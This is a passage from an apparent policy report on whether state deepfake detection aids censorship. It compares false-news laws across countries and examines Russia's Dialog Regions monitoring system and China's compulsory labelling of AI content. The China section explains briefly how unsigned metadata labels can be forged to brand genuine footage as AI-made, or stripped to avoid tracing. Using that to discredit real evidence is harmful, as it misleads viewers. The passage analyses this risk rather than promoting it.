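Many countries have laws like Brava's. Lim and Bradshaw (2023), in *Chilling Legislation*, searched databases, news reports and legislative proposals for 178 countries and territories for laws that mention terms such as "fake news" or "disinformation". They found 105 laws in 78 countries between 2011 and 2022. Governments passed 91 of them from 2016 onwards, including 36 in 2020.

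Lim and Bradshaw also used figures from the Committee to Protect Journalists, a press-freedom group, which show 22 journalists in prison on false-news charges in 2011–2015 and 225 in 2016–2022, a rise from about 4 a year to 32. The committee's annual census counts the journalists in prison on a single day, so the totals probably include some people more than once. Double counting alone is unlikely to explain such a steep rise, but the timing does not prove that the new laws caused it. Egypt accounted for 19 of the journalists jailed in 2018.

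For their newer study, Bradshaw and colleagues searched 177 countries and found that 80 had passed or amended such laws between 2010 and 2022. The table shows how many provisions of each kind they found under each type of government.

| Kind of provision | Liberal democracies | Electoral democracies | Electoral autocracies | Closed autocracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prison terms | 5 | 16 | 29 | 16 |
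| Fines | 2 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| Content controls | 1 | 3 | 18 | 10 |
| Administrative duties | 2 | 3 | 11 | 6 |

Autocracies account for 28 of the 32 provisions that force content to be removed or corrected. Prison terms are more evenly spread, but in liberal democracies they tend to apply to social media executives or to people who knowingly interfere in elections for a foreign government, while in autocracies they often apply to journalists and ordinary users.

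Dragomir combined the 2023 list of laws with data on media ownership and control, and found that over 90% of the countries with such laws have state-controlled or partly state-controlled media. This figure proves little without a comparison with countries that have no such law, because state control of the media is common everywhere. Dragomir also mentions Denmark, which in 2019 criminalised disinformation that helps foreign states influence public opinion, and finds no evidence that the law has harmed the press.

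Abbas and colleagues compared countries' laws using a World Bank score for the rule of law, on which the world average is about zero. Countries whose laws include the power to order corrections have a median score of −0.38, against 0.05 for countries without it, and the gap is similar for the power to rule on whether content is true. For the power to order removals there is almost no gap (−0.16 against −0.13). So countries where the rule of law is weak are more likely to let officials declare content untrue, but about as likely as others to let them order its removal. Abbas and colleagues make no causal claims from this correlation, and they searched mostly in English and left out state and provincial laws.

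*Lawful but Awful* (2025), an earlier study from the same research project, found that countries rated "not free" were still the most likely to have laws on false information, but that "free" countries were catching up.

### Censorship without detectors

The main objection to this argument is that governments jailed most of these journalists without using a deepfake detector. China began its Golden Shield project, which filters the internet and monitors its users, in 1998. Russia fined a journalist over a post about Covid-19 during the pandemic. If both governments would have deleted the same posts and punished the same people without detectors, detectors may aid censorship without causing it. Campaigners against censorship should then focus on courts and laws rather than software.

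Much of the evidence supports this objection. In an interview with Cheung (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that the Chinese state's control depends less on facial recognition and location tracking than on the party's huge human organisation. Carter and Carter cite research finding that Chinese censorship depends heavily on the government's ability to make domestic companies delete content. Governments that lack one legal pretext can also usually find another. Iran often jails journalists for false information under old defamation laws, and about nine in ten of the journalists imprisoned worldwide in 2022 were held on charges other than false information.

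But a government that already censors may censor more with a better tool, so the relevant comparison is between that government with the tool and without it. The autocracies that bought Huawei equipment already used far more digital surveillance than democracies did, and their repression still rose above the level that Carter and Carter estimated for them without the equipment. Dragu and Lupu (2023), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, reach a compatible result with a mathematical model in which technology helps opponents to mobilise and also helps the government to stop them in advance, and the second effect can outweigh the first. The model establishes only that this is possible, but that is enough to keep the objection from being decisive.

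The objection is also weakest for countries that do not yet censor much. In China, a detector joins many censorship tools that already work. In a country whose courts are losing their independence, a national scanning system might give the government an ability it lacks and could not build quickly. Detection could therefore affect censorship most in countries between Arden and Brava.

### What a detector could add

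Most of the gain in scale would come from the scanning system around the detector. At two minutes a post, 500 reviewers on eight-hour shifts could check only about 0.1% of 100 million posts a day. If software first picks out the posts that show or mention the president, the same reviewers can concentrate on those. The detector would be poor at finding criticism, because it looks for signs of AI and a critic's genuine video may contain none. But a state that builds a national detection system also builds a way to collect and search posts, which it can use to look for other content.

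Deleting a post quickly has more effect because fewer people have seen it. Pei distinguishes between cracking down after something happens and "preventive repression", which stops it from happening. A system that flags a clip within minutes suits a government that wants to prevent a protest.

Besides saving wages, software also makes control easier in other ways. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) argues that dictators do not know which citizens truly oppose them, so they buy support with benefits for everyone. Digital surveillance identifies the opponents, and the dictator can then replace some of those benefits with targeted repression. In *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, Xu (2020) ran a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. The results suggest that digital surveillance damages people's trust in each other and the regime's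 legitimacy less than human informers do, because no person intrudes on anyone's private life. The students' answers about surveillance may not reflect how the public feels about deleted posts.

A detector's most distinctive contribution to censorship could be a technical justification that does not look political. Even authoritarian governments look for ways to justify censorship, and Bradshaw and colleagues show that they often borrow justifications from abroad. Kyrgyzstan cited British, French and German measures when it passed a law on manipulated information, and Turkish officials compared their rules to Germany's. With a detector, a ministry that deleted a genuine video of police beating a protester could say that the software had found the video 87% likely to be AI-generated, and few viewers could check.

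Central detection could become censorship even if the detector is accurate. If most people come to use AI to edit, translate or narrate what they post, a rule letting officials remove undeclared synthetic content will cover a large share of political speech. Officials could then choose whom to enforce it against. This is still mostly conjecture, because the cross-national studies measured laws and telecommunications equipment, not detectors.

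### The case for state detection

A government that refused to use detectors would also fail people. Free-speech principles did not prevent an investigation of the fraud on the deepfaked video call in Hong Kong. When a detector flags a payment, banks and police can delay it and call the customer, and an honest person loses an hour if the flag is wrong. Abbas and colleagues found 28 laws that specifically target fraud as part of the response to false information.

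Sexual deepfakes harm identifiable people, usually women and girls, who know that they did not consent. South Korean police received about 156 reports of deepfake sexual offences in 2021 and 812 in the first nine months of 2024. They caught 387 suspects in those nine months, compared with about 16 arrests in the previous three years. The increase came alongside a dedicated police task force and much greater public attention, and it shows that a state can do much more for victims when it tries. It is weaker evidence that the state needs to scan everyone's posts, because victims who report an image already know that it is fake. A search tool would mainly help to find copies for platforms to take down.

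Elections are a harder case, because a convincing forgery that appears two days before a vote can do its damage before a court meets. In Argentina's 2023 presidential election, both main candidates used AI to create deepfakes for their campaigns. Platforms may not act in time either, and in 2025 Meta ended its outside fact-checking programme in the United States. A public agency with trained staff and good tools could quickly tell voters that a clip is a forgery, and voters can remove the government that runs the agency, whereas they cannot remove a technology company's management. Singapore has banned online election advertising that realistically shows candidates doing or saying things they did not.

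The same urgency makes mistakes more harmful. If an agency removes a genuine clip two days before a vote, no appeal can undo the harm. Removal requests also often come from candidates already in office. A quick public finding that leaves the clip online would meet most of the need with less risk.

The case for state detection is therefore strongest where a victim has complained, the harm does not depend on anybody's politics, and the agency can reverse its action. It is much weaker for a system that searches all public posts for falsehoods about the government. Lawmakers have begun to write narrower rules. Abbas and colleagues found almost no mention of deepfakes or AI-generated content in instruments from before 2020, but 17 of those adopted between 2023 and 2025 refer to them. Most broad false-news laws are still in force.

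### Five questions for every system

A government can describe almost any system as protection against deepfakes, so comparing Russia, China and Europe requires asking what each system does. The five questions below follow the premises of the argument.

1. What does it scan? It may open only the files that people submit, search public posts for a list of faces and words, or cover private messages as well.
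2. How does it define its target? The definition may stop at content made by AI, or it may extend to content that officials consider false or harmful.
3. What follows a flag? The result may be a report, a label, a deletion, a fine or a prosecution, and a person may or may not check the flag first.
4. Who can appeal, and to whom? A useful appeal goes to somebody independent of the agency, who can see the score and the threshold and can decide while the post still matters.
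5. Who is exempt? Nobody can observe officials' motives directly, but outsiders can often find out whether the rules apply to state broadcasters, ministers and the ruling party's own campaign videos. An exemption may be written into the law, or officials may create one quietly by setting a higher threshold for some accounts.

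## Russia: a state monitoring system joined to laws against false news

Russia is the nearest real case to the imaginary Brava because it has both a national system that looks for deepfakes and false-news laws that carry prison sentences. Dialog Regions, a state-funded nonprofit that monitors social media for the authorities, runs the system and described its technology in a slide presentation on countering AI-generated content, *Опыт противодействия АНО «Диалог Регионы» генеративному контенту* (Dialog Regions, 2026). The slides cover collection and detection in some detail but contain very little on what happens to a post after it is flagged, so this section relies on Russian law and journalists' investigations for that part.

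### Who runs Dialog Regions

Moscow's city government created the parent organisation, Dialog, in 2019 to improve its communication with residents. A subsidiary, Dialog Regions, took over the work outside the capital in 2020. Meduza's *Russia’s sprawling wartime fake news machine* (2023), a joint investigation by the exiled outlet and two other independent newsrooms, found that Dialog Regions employed more than 2,500 people in 2022 and received over 6.5 billion roubles (about $67 million) from the Ministry of Digital Development. Dialog Regions is formally an "autonomous nonprofit organisation", one of many that the Russian state funds. Meduza's *State controlled autonomy* (2024) puts their subsidies for 2023 at 59 billion roubles.

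Dialog's autonomy appears to be nominal. Russian Election Monitor's *Operation “Legitimacy”* (2025) describes it as a state-controlled organisation supervised by the Presidential Administration. Its director, Vladimir Tabak, previously held posts in the administration, and a former colleague told Meduza that Tabak had made his career under Sergey Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff. A public authority therefore controls detection in Russia.

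Much of the organisation's everyday work is unrelated to fakes. Its regional management centres search social media for complaints about problems such as unrepaired roads or missing medicine, and press the responsible ministry to set a deadline for fixing them. A deputy governor called this "a godsend", and an employee of a company that had worked with Dialog thought it kept people satisfied enough not to ask for democracy. The work gets roads repaired, but it also gives the authorities a continuous record of what people are angry about, which would be useful to them even without deepfakes.

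### What the system scans

Dialog Regions says it automatically monitors 81,000 media outlets and 2.4 billion social media accounts. The second figure is about sixteen accounts per resident of Russia, so it must include many foreign, duplicate or dormant accounts. The software presumably searches them for words and topics and does not analyse every post. People can also send in suspicious material through chatbots. The listed sources do not include private messages.

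Zefir, the organisation's tool for audio and video, follows a much shorter list of more than 8,000 sources. It transcribes and translates speech, looks for duplicates and the original recording, and picks out the people who appear or speak. Five models look for deepfakes and one looks for synthetic voices. The results include heat maps of suspicious areas of the picture and an estimate of which AI models the forger used. Dialog Regions promises to check an item in under five minutes.

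Some of this is good practice. The search for an earlier copy can expose genuine footage with a false caption. Dialog Regions reports training its models more than 70 times in two years, which should help them keep up with new generators. But the slides give no false-positive rate or threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how often Zefir flags genuine recordings.

Zefir's other functions work just as well on genuine recordings. Transcription turns every video on the list into searchable text, so an operator can find people complaining about a governor without the deepfake models. The slides do not list the 8,000 sources, which could be opposition channels or anonymous channels that spread forged decrees.

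A third component, FakeChecker, is a dashboard and database that stores messages containing what Dialog Regions considers unreliable information and tracks each one through the whole process. For 2026, the organisation planned to combine its main detection tools into a single verification service and to introduce AI moderation on "domestic and friendly" platforms. If platforms adopted such moderation, it could remove posts without an official signing an order.

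### Eight million fakes and 627 deepfakes

Dialog Regions publishes separate totals for fakes and for deepfakes. The last column below divides one by the other.

| Year | Fakes found | Deepfakes found | Fakes per deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12 million | 24 | 500,000 |
| 2024 | 7.4 million | 84 | 88,000 |
| 2025 | 8 million | 627 | 12,800 |

At face value, a flawless deepfake detector would have been useless against more than 99.99% of what the organisation counted as fake in 2025.

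The two totals may not be counts of the same thing, though. Eight million is probably the number of posts, including reposts, while 627 may be the number of distinct clips. Dialog Regions also says that one in three Russians comes across deepfakes on social media at least once a week, as the Nizhny Novgorod news agency NIA reported in *Россияне стали чаще сталкиваться с дипфейками* (2026). That would be hard to explain if only 627 posts contained them. The detection company VisionLabs had counted about 900 unique deepfakes by September 2026, a similar figure, according to *Поймали в нейросети* (Merkel, 2026). If each of the 627 clips had appeared in 1,000 posts, deepfakes would make up about 8% of the eight million. They would make up half only if each clip had appeared more than 6,000 times.

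Most of these fakes therefore appear to be ordinary posts that somebody has judged untrue. The slides do not define a fake or explain who makes that judgement. The chart of yearly totals has labels for Covid-19, the war in Ukraine, mobilisation, major emergencies, elections and the Ukrainian incursion into the Kursk region. False rumours spread quickly during such events, but officials also have the strongest reasons then to deny things that are true.

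Dialog Regions' count of deepfakes rose 26-fold in two years, with 288 in the last quarter of 2025 alone. Forgers made 81% of that year's deepfakes by swapping a face, altering lip movements in existing video, or both. They generated 17% entirely from a written prompt, a method that Dialog Regions had not seen in 2024. Zefir's search for the original recording does not work on those, because no original exists.

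The organisation's example of a deepfake is a clip in which a resident of Kursk sharply criticises the executive authorities on the state news channel Rossiya 24. If the finding is correct, the broadcast never took place, and viewers who believed it had were wrong. The criticism itself may well have been fair. Ukrainian troops crossed into the region in August 2024, and displaced residents later protested about compensation for their homes. In April 2025 investigators detained Alexei Smirnov, who had recently been the region's governor, in a fraud case over the building of border defences. Dialog Regions says whom the clip criticises but does not mention any false statement in it.

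A case from July 2026 closely resembles the hypothetical clip of the governor and the reservoir. A video showed the head of the Udmurtia region talking about damage to an oil depot. The broadcaster Moskva 24 reported in *Мошенники распространили дипфейк с главой Удмуртии о повреждении нефтебазы* (2026) that the regional management centre had confirmed that AI produced the video. The story was at least believable, because Ukrainian drones have hit many Russian oil depots. The centre may well be right about the video, but it works with the regional government, whose leader the video showed. Whether the depot was damaged is also a separate question, as it was with the reservoir.

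### From a flag to a blocked page or a prison sentence

In Dialog Regions' diagram of its work, cases go from a central information system either to "media handling" or to "routing". Media handling means a public rebuttal through news outlets, experts and social networks. Its public brand is Lapsha Media, a fact-checking project named after a Russian idiom for lying to someone, "hanging noodles (*lapsha*) on their ears". Dialog Regions has also taken the model abroad. With the state news agency TASS and other partners, it set up the Global Fact-Checking Network, which opened in 2025. The network's name closely resembles that of the International Fact-Checking Network, an established association based in the United States.

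Routing presumably means sending the case to another body, but the slides do not name one. The case might go to a ministry that publishes an answer or to police who open a file. This is the most important gap in the public description of the system, because the consequences for the person who posted the item depend on which body receives the case.

Russia's laws against false news could be applied to content that the monitoring system detects. Since March 2019 the Code of Administrative Offences has punished people who spread unreliable information of public significance as if it were fact, where it threatens life, property, public order or infrastructure. Fines for individuals start at 30,000 roubles and can reach 400,000 in the most serious cases. A companion law lets the Prosecutor General's Office declare such information false and have Roskomnadzor, the media and internet regulator,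 block it without first getting a court order.

In March 2022, eight days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Russia made it a crime to spread knowingly false information about its armed forces. The maximum sentence is now five years for the basic offence, ten if, for example, the offender used an official position or acted out of political hatred, and fifteen if the consequences were grave. Roskomnadzor had already told the media to use only official Russian sources when reporting on the invasion. In practice, a report that contradicts the Defence Ministry is therefore likely to count as false.

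Prosecutors have brought hundreds of criminal cases under the 2022 article. Courts have also heard thousands of cases under a related rule against "discrediting" the army, which does not require the statement to be false. Alexei Gorinov, a Moscow district councillor, received seven years in prison in July 2022 for saying at a council meeting that children were dying in Ukraine. The opposition politician Ilya Yashin received eight and a half years that December for a YouTube broadcast about the killings in Bucha. Both men spoke in their own names and the recordings were genuine, so an accurate deepfake detector would not have flagged them.

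The authorities used the blocking power just as broadly. In the first days of March 2022 they blocked the websites of the radio station Echo of Moscow and the television channel Dozhd over their war coverage, and soon afterwards they blocked the websites of the BBC's Russian service and Meduza.

Publishers and defendants can appeal only to Russian courts, and publishers can do so only after the block. In the criminal cases, prosecutors have used Defence Ministry statements as proof that a claim was false, so the defence has to disprove the state's account before state judges. Russia no longer carries out the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which condemned these practices in 2025. The slides contain no mention of a way to contest an entry in FakeChecker.

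Roskomnadzor has its own AI system, which does a different job from Zefir. According to Meduza's *Russia rolls out AI-powered Internet traffic filtering system* (2026), which cites Forbes Russia, the regulator built a machine-learning traffic filter for 2.27 billion roubles to supplement TSPU, the filtering equipment Russia already uses on internet traffic. A traffic filter blocks or allows connections based on signs such as their destination or the pattern of their data. It does not estimate whether a video is AI-generated, and encryption would usually hide the video from it anyway. Roskomnadzor has disclosed little more than that the filter uses a Russian-made model on its own infrastructure.

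The filter helps enforce a block once somebody has ordered one. In October 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development proposed using AI to find and block VPNs, which Russians use to get around blocks. Experts warned that such models could block the wrong things, especially early on. The federal budget sets aside a record 60 billion roubles for traffic filtering over three years, or about 20 billion a year, three times what Dialog Regions received from the ministry in 2022.

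This supports the objection that detectors do little of the censoring. The courts sent Gorinov and Yashin to prison before Dialog Regions had counted a hundred deepfakes in a year. The monitoring system could still make censorship faster and give it a technical-sounding justification, without a new law.

### The monitor's own fakes

Dialog's own record is the strongest reason to doubt its verdicts. According to employees and internal documents in the 2023 investigation, Dialog began inventing stories about Ukraine a few months into the invasion, with at least 60 people taking part. One story was that Muslims in Germany had put up flyers telling Ukrainian refugees to leave, but Dialog staff had put the flyers on the windows of a business centre near their Moscow office. Another was that notices in Kharkiv told residents to leave their flats unlocked for soldiers. A source who had worked with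 Dialog said the photographs showed doors in a Moscow apartment block. A report to the Presidential Administration marked the Kharkiv story as a success because the city's authorities had felt obliged to deny it.

The journalists also obtained a manual on how to "debunk" news when there is no factual basis for doing so. It recommends attacking the source, pointing out that no photo or video confirms the report, and asking who benefits. Detection could make this method harder to counter, because officials can also dismiss reports that do have video as deepfakes.

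A source who had worked with Dialog said that one of Tabak's deputies also ran War on Fakes, a Telegram channel that presented itself as a fact-checker and had more than 600,000 followers in 2023. After a Russian missile hit a block of flats in Dnipro and killed 46 people, the channel claimed that Ukrainian air defences had caused a gas explosion that killed them.

American officials made overlapping allegations when they sanctioned Dialog, Dialog Regions and Tabak on 4 September 2024 (Locke Lord, *OFAC Takes Action Against Russian Political Disinformation and New Sanctions Evasion Tactics*, 2024). U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action as Part of a U.S. Government Response* links Dialog to Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation that used deepfakes, and says that Tabak and Dialog worked on fake posts for War on Fakes and a related site in 2022. It alleges that in late 2023 Dialog's staff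 identified American, British and other public figures as possible targets for deepfakes. In May 2024 Tabak and officials of Dialog Regions allegedly discussed with the Russian government how to create automated accounts that would spread false information about American polling places. If these allegations are true, the organisation was planning to make deepfakes while it was training models to detect them.

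The investigation relied heavily on leaked files and anonymous employees, and the Treasury announced its conclusions without publishing the documents behind them. The Kremlin has consistently denied interfering in American elections. But the journalists and the Treasury agree on Tabak's role and on the link to War on Fakes, and the journalists published their findings a year before the Treasury did. The European Union sanctioned Dialog before the United States did. In July 2026 the EU also sanctioned Tabak personally, as the Russian state broadcaster reported in *ЕС ввёл санкции против гендиректора АНО «Диалог» Владимира Табака* (RT, 2026).

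Russian law does not need to exempt Dialog's own stories. Dialog Regions decides what goes into FakeChecker, so it can simply leave them out.

### Optional labels and an unbuilt public service

Russia has been more cautious about requiring labels on AI content than about restricting false news. In November 2025 a bill in the Duma, the lower house of parliament, proposed a visible label and a machine-readable mark for every video that AI had made or altered. *Не потерять себя* (Mikolenko, 2026) reports that the Duma rejected the bill in June 2026 and that labelling became part of a general law on AI. Compulsory labelling was removed from that law before it passed. Business FM's *Маркировку ИИ-контента в России сделают добровольной* (2026) reported in July that the final version only required platforms to give users the option of labelling AI content.

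President Putin signed Law 243-FZ later that month. Anyone who uses a large AI model to make audio or visual material may attach a warning in a form agreed with the model's provider, according to RIA Novosti's *Путин подписал закон о маркировке контента с использованием ИИ* (2026). From 1 March 2027, platforms with more than 500,000 daily users in Russia must make it technically possible to attach these warnings. They do not have to look for unlabelled content, as the media specialist Ekaterina Dashevskaya explained in *Кнопка для нейросети* (Venzhega, 2026).

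The voluntary rule suits a law whose stated purpose is to support the development of AI. A duty on every user would also be hard to enforce unless somebody searched for violations, which the law does not ask platforms to do. The rule offers almost no protection against forgery, because someone who forges a governor's speech will not press the button to label it. Anton Nemkin, a senior member of the Duma's digital committee, conceded this in October, saying that a technical button was not enough and that labels had to stay attached and visible. State broadcaster RT reported his remarks in *Российские платформы введут маркировку ИИ-контента с марта* (2026).

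For free expression, however, the weak rule is safer, since a missing label gives officials no grounds to act. Two drafts from August 2026 could change that. *Российских пользователей обяжут маркировать материалы, созданные нейросетями* (CNews, 2026) reports that a working group of a presidential council on civil law proposed requiring users to label AI-made images, audio and video in a format set by the state, but had not yet fixed a penalty. *Госдума РФ пометит контент* (Ivanov, 2026) describes a separate Duma bill that would require developers of large models to label content and let the government choose the form of the label. The developers' duty would probably miss most deliberate forgers, who can use open-source models. The users' duty is more dangerous for speech. If parliament added a fine, officials could punish someone for an accurate but unlabelled AI-made video without proving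 it false, and could use Zefir to search for offenders. In late October Nemkin was still saying that the arrangement beginning in March would be voluntary.

Citizens still lack a public tool for detecting AI-generated content. In March 2024 the Ministry of Digital Development was planning a platform for detecting deepfakes on the prime minister's instructions, according to www1.ru's *Ministry of Digital Affairs to Hunt Deepfakes*. In November 2025 the ministry was still discussing the possibility. In a speech reported in www1.ru's *AI content detection service planned for development in Russia*, deputy minister Alexander Shoitov compared the idea to Multiscanner, a service that checks files for viruses, and said that citizens would be able to submit a file and learn whether a human or AI had produced it. There is no sign of a launch since then. It is unclear whether Dialog Regions' planned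 verification service is the same project.

A detection service that checked only the files people submitted would pose little threat to speech, and there is a need for one. Mikolenko cites research in which deepfake fraud in Russia grew 2.3-fold in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, although it made up no more than 1% of all fraud. The state has so far given priority to monitoring the public over providing such a service.

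### The Duma election of September 2026

Russians elected a new Duma on 18–20 September 2026, in what officials called the first campaign with widespread use of generative AI. On 2 May, Putin had signed a law that bans AI-generated images and voices of real, fictional and dead people from campaign material without their written consent. *Presidential Administration Names AI as Key Challenge During State Duma Elections* (www1.ru, 2026) reports that candidates may use their own digital likeness. Because fictional characters cannot consent and the dead can no longer do so, the rule seems to ban their use completely. It applies whether or not the material deceives anyone, so even an obvious AI-generated cartoon of a dead Soviet leader complaining about today's prices would apparently break it. The rule apparently does not cover false claims in text written by a person.

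The officials who ran the vote talked much more about fakes in general than about deepfakes. Ella Pamfilova, head of the Central Election Commission, said on 26 August that more than 300,000 fake statements meant to discredit the election were circulating online, and blamed "Western foes" and Russians who had moved abroad. *ЦИК выявил более 300 тысяч фейков, направленных на дискредитацию выборов* (2026), published in the parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета, gives no method for the count. A true report of ballot-stuffing would also discredit an election, so that effect does not show that a statement is false. During the vote, Pamfilova also said that deepfakes were circulating and that their number would grow, as RIA Novosti reported in *Памфилова сообщила о распространении дипфейков на выборах* (2026). Roskomnadzor announced that it had recorded outside interference, including forged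 accounts of political parties, according to Moskva 24's *Роскомнадзор зафиксировал вмешательство извне в процесс выборов* (2026). Zefir was probably running throughout, but these announcements consisted of totals and warnings, which outsiders cannot check the way they could a published list of clips with their scores.

Dialog Regions took part in election campaigning itself. Meduza's *We thought we'd return the favor* (2024) describes a leaked 2023 plan for online election campaigning by Andrey Tsepelev, the deputy head of Dialog Regions. Dialog had taken clips from an old interview by Yuri Dud, a popular interviewer whom the state has declared a "foreign agent", and added captions such as "Dud recommends" that urged people to vote. It then paid to show the clips only to critics of the government. The captions were misleading but the footage was genuine, so a deepfake detector would not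 have flagged the clips.

Russian Election Monitor reports that, according to leaked correspondence, the sitting governor's campaign in Irkutsk's 2025 election set aside about 50 million roubles for Dialog's work on social media. One email described a network of automated accounts that could fill comment sections with praise and drown out criticism. Nobody has verified the leak, although experts who know the region's elections found the figures credible.

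Nine days before voting began, Tsepelev said that individual fakes could not destroy trust in the election, citing the observers and the cameras that film polling stations and ballot boxes around the clock, according to the legal news agency RAPSI's *Единичные фейки не разрушат доверие россиян к выборам* (2026). On 17 September, however, Pamfilova warned that intruders could use AI to alter live video from those cameras, so that a person standing in a polling station would appear to do something completely different, as Lenta.ru's *Памфилова заявила о вероятности дипфейков в прямом эфире* (2026) reported. Polling-station cameras provided some of the clearest evidence of ballot-stuffing in the 2018 presidential election. Although such an attack may be possible, her warning would let officials dismiss similar footage as fake, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend.

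## China: compulsory labels, traceable files and duties on platforms

Russia searches for fakes centrally and leaves labels optional, whereas China makes labels compulsory and leaves detection largely to companies. Since 1 September 2025, companies that run AI tools in China have had to mark what those tools produce, and social media platforms have had to look for the marks and warn viewers. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, does not appear to run a national deepfake detector, but it punishes companies that label or check content badly.

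### The rules and Beijing's reasons for them

A 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms first required Chinese platforms to label synthetic content. In 2022 the CAC and other agencies issued rules on "deep synthesis", their term for technology such as face swaps, voice clones and text generators. These rules require providers to check their users' real identities, put visible labels on content that could mislead the public, and report illegal output to the authorities. Rules on generative AI followed in 2023. None of the three set a common technical format, so one company's software generally could not read another company's marks.

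The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) and a compulsory national standard, GB 45438-2025, filled that gap. The Measures cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes that AI has generated or synthesised. This definition is technical and applies whether or not the content is true.

In a question-and-answer text translated in Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, the CAC justified the rules by saying that labels would help users recognise false information and would establish what AI had generated, who had generated it and where it came from. After the January 2025 earthquake in Shigatse, Tibet, for example, many people shared an AI-generated picture of a child trapped under rubble. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026)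 reports that more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips were made in China in 2025, 14 times as many as in 2024.

Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's technology bureau, gave a more political account of the labeling rules in February 2026. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* translates it in full. Yu mentions fraud and the rights of internet users, but also social stability, national security and the decisions of the Communist Party's leadership. Chinese officials add that other governments want AI-generated content marked, and cite the EU's AI Act as one example.

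### What a label contains

Under the standard, an explicit label on an image must contain the term for AI and the word "generated" or "synthesised", sit at an edge or corner, and be at least 5% as tall as the image's shortest side. A video must show such a label in its opening frames for at least two seconds. On a phone video 1,080 pixels wide, the characters must be at least 54 pixels high. A text can carry a small raised "AI". Audio can carry a spoken notice or the Morse code for "AI" (short-long, short-short).

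The implicit label is a line of text in the file's metadata, under a name that includes "AIGC", for AI-generated content. It has these entries:

| Entry | What it records |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 if the content is synthetic, 2 if it may be, 3 if a platform suspects it |
| ContentProducer | The name or code of the company whose tool made the content |
| ProduceID | That company's unique number for the item |
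| ContentPropagator | The name or code of the platform that distributed it |
| PropagateID | That platform's unique number for the item |
| ReservedCode1, ReservedCode2 | Optional security data, such as a digital signature |

The standard permits watermarks but does not require them. Yu explains that many small and medium-sized sites lack the skills to handle watermarks, so the authorities chose metadata as the cheaper method. As a result, the implicit label is easy to lose.

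The signature is optional, and without one the implicit label is ordinary text that anyone with free metadata-editing software could write into any file. Someone trying to discredit genuine footage of a factory fire could add a label with the value 1, and the next platform would tell viewers that AI had made the footage. The Measures forbid forging labels, but a platform that receives an unsigned label cannot tell from the file alone whether the label is genuine.

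### One file, from generator to platform

If someone uses Jimeng AI, the Chinese version of ByteDance's video generator Dreamina, to make a twenty-second clip of a flooded town, the tool puts a visible label in the opening frames. It also writes the implicit label, which contains the value 1, the tool's code and a number for the clip. Because nobody has distributed the clip yet, the tool also lists itself as the distributor.

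The user then uploads the clip to Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Douyin reads the metadata, finds the value 1, and must display a notice that the content is synthetic. It also replaces the distributor's entries with its own code and number. If another user downloads the clip and posts it on the microblogging site Weibo, Weibo does the same and overwrites Douyin's entries, because the standard allows only one implicit label per file. The final file identifies Jimeng and Weibo but not Douyin. Yu says that recording every platform would make tracing easier but would require too much storage and processing from platforms.

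Platforms must also warn viewers that a file may be synthetic if it has lost its metadata but the user declares that AI made it. If the user declares nothing about such a file but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, it must tell viewers that the file is suspected synthetic content. If the platform finds nothing, it posts the file without a notice.

This scale is sensible because it separates a detector's guess from a record that the generator wrote. But a platform that suspects a clip is AI-generated must write that suspicion into the file's metadata, so a wrong guess can spread to other platforms. If someone downloads a genuine video marked as suspected and posts it elsewhere, the mark may stay in the file, and the next platform has no obvious reason to doubt it.

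Users can also ask an AI service for output without a visible label. This option would let a film studio, for example, keep an "AI-generated" label off its opening shot. The service may agree if the user accepts responsibility for labelling the content, but it must keep a log of recipients for at least six months. Services therefore hold lists of people who have obtained unlabelled material.

According to Yu, the main AI services added labels to more than 150 billion items in the first four months, and the main platforms put notices on more than 220 million posts. The first figure is probably so much larger because most of those items were chatbot answers that nobody published. Neither figure shows how much synthetic content went out unlabelled. In a survey one month after the rules took effect, 76.4% of respondents had clearly noticed more labels and 60% thought they worked as a warning.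 The survey came from the secretariat of the committee that wrote the technical guidance.

### From a number to a name

The implicit label contains a number issued by the AI company, but not the user's name. The deep-synthesis rules require providers to verify users' identities, typically through a phone number registered to an identity card, so the company can presumably match the label's number to an account and the account to a person. The Measures instruct companies to share label information to help fight crime, and do not mention a court order. According to Xinhua, the invisible metadata exists "for tracing responsibility".

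Chinese police could already find whoever posted something, because platforms also verify identities. The label adds a way to find whoever made it. In China, the hypothetical water-company employee who made the clip about the reservoir might send it to a friend abroad, who passes it to a stranger, who posts it. The platform's records would lead only to the stranger, but the number in the implicit label, if the label had survived, would lead to the employee.

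This helps fraud investigators a great deal, since the person who clones a voice may not be the one who uses it on the telephone. But the number works equally well for both investigations, and careful criminals are better at avoiding it. They can remove the metadata, or use their own computer to run an open-source model that writes no label. The employee using a popular phone app may not know that the metadata exists.

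It is unclear how often police use the numbers. In the cases they have publicised, the suspects mostly posted the material themselves, so an ordinary platform record would have been enough to trace them. Yu's plans would make the trace harder to break. They include digital watermarks, better recognition of synthetic content, and arrangements for platforms to read and accept each other's implicit labels. Yu also wants action against tools that undermine labelling, presumably including software that strips metadata for privacy.

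### Who does the detecting

Platforms have no formal duty to detect synthetic content, which Yu attributes to the limits of their technical abilities. The system relies on metadata, users' declarations, and any traces a platform happens to find.

In practice, the CAC has pushed platforms a long way towards detection. In a notice of 2 September 2026, which appears in 中国网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), it praised Douyin, Weibo, Tencent and seven other companies for improving their recognition models and enlarging their databases of faces, voiceprints and known violations. It also reported that its Beijing branch had "guided" platforms to upgrade their content review. The notice does not specify whose faces are in the databases, although a platform can protect only the people it has on file.

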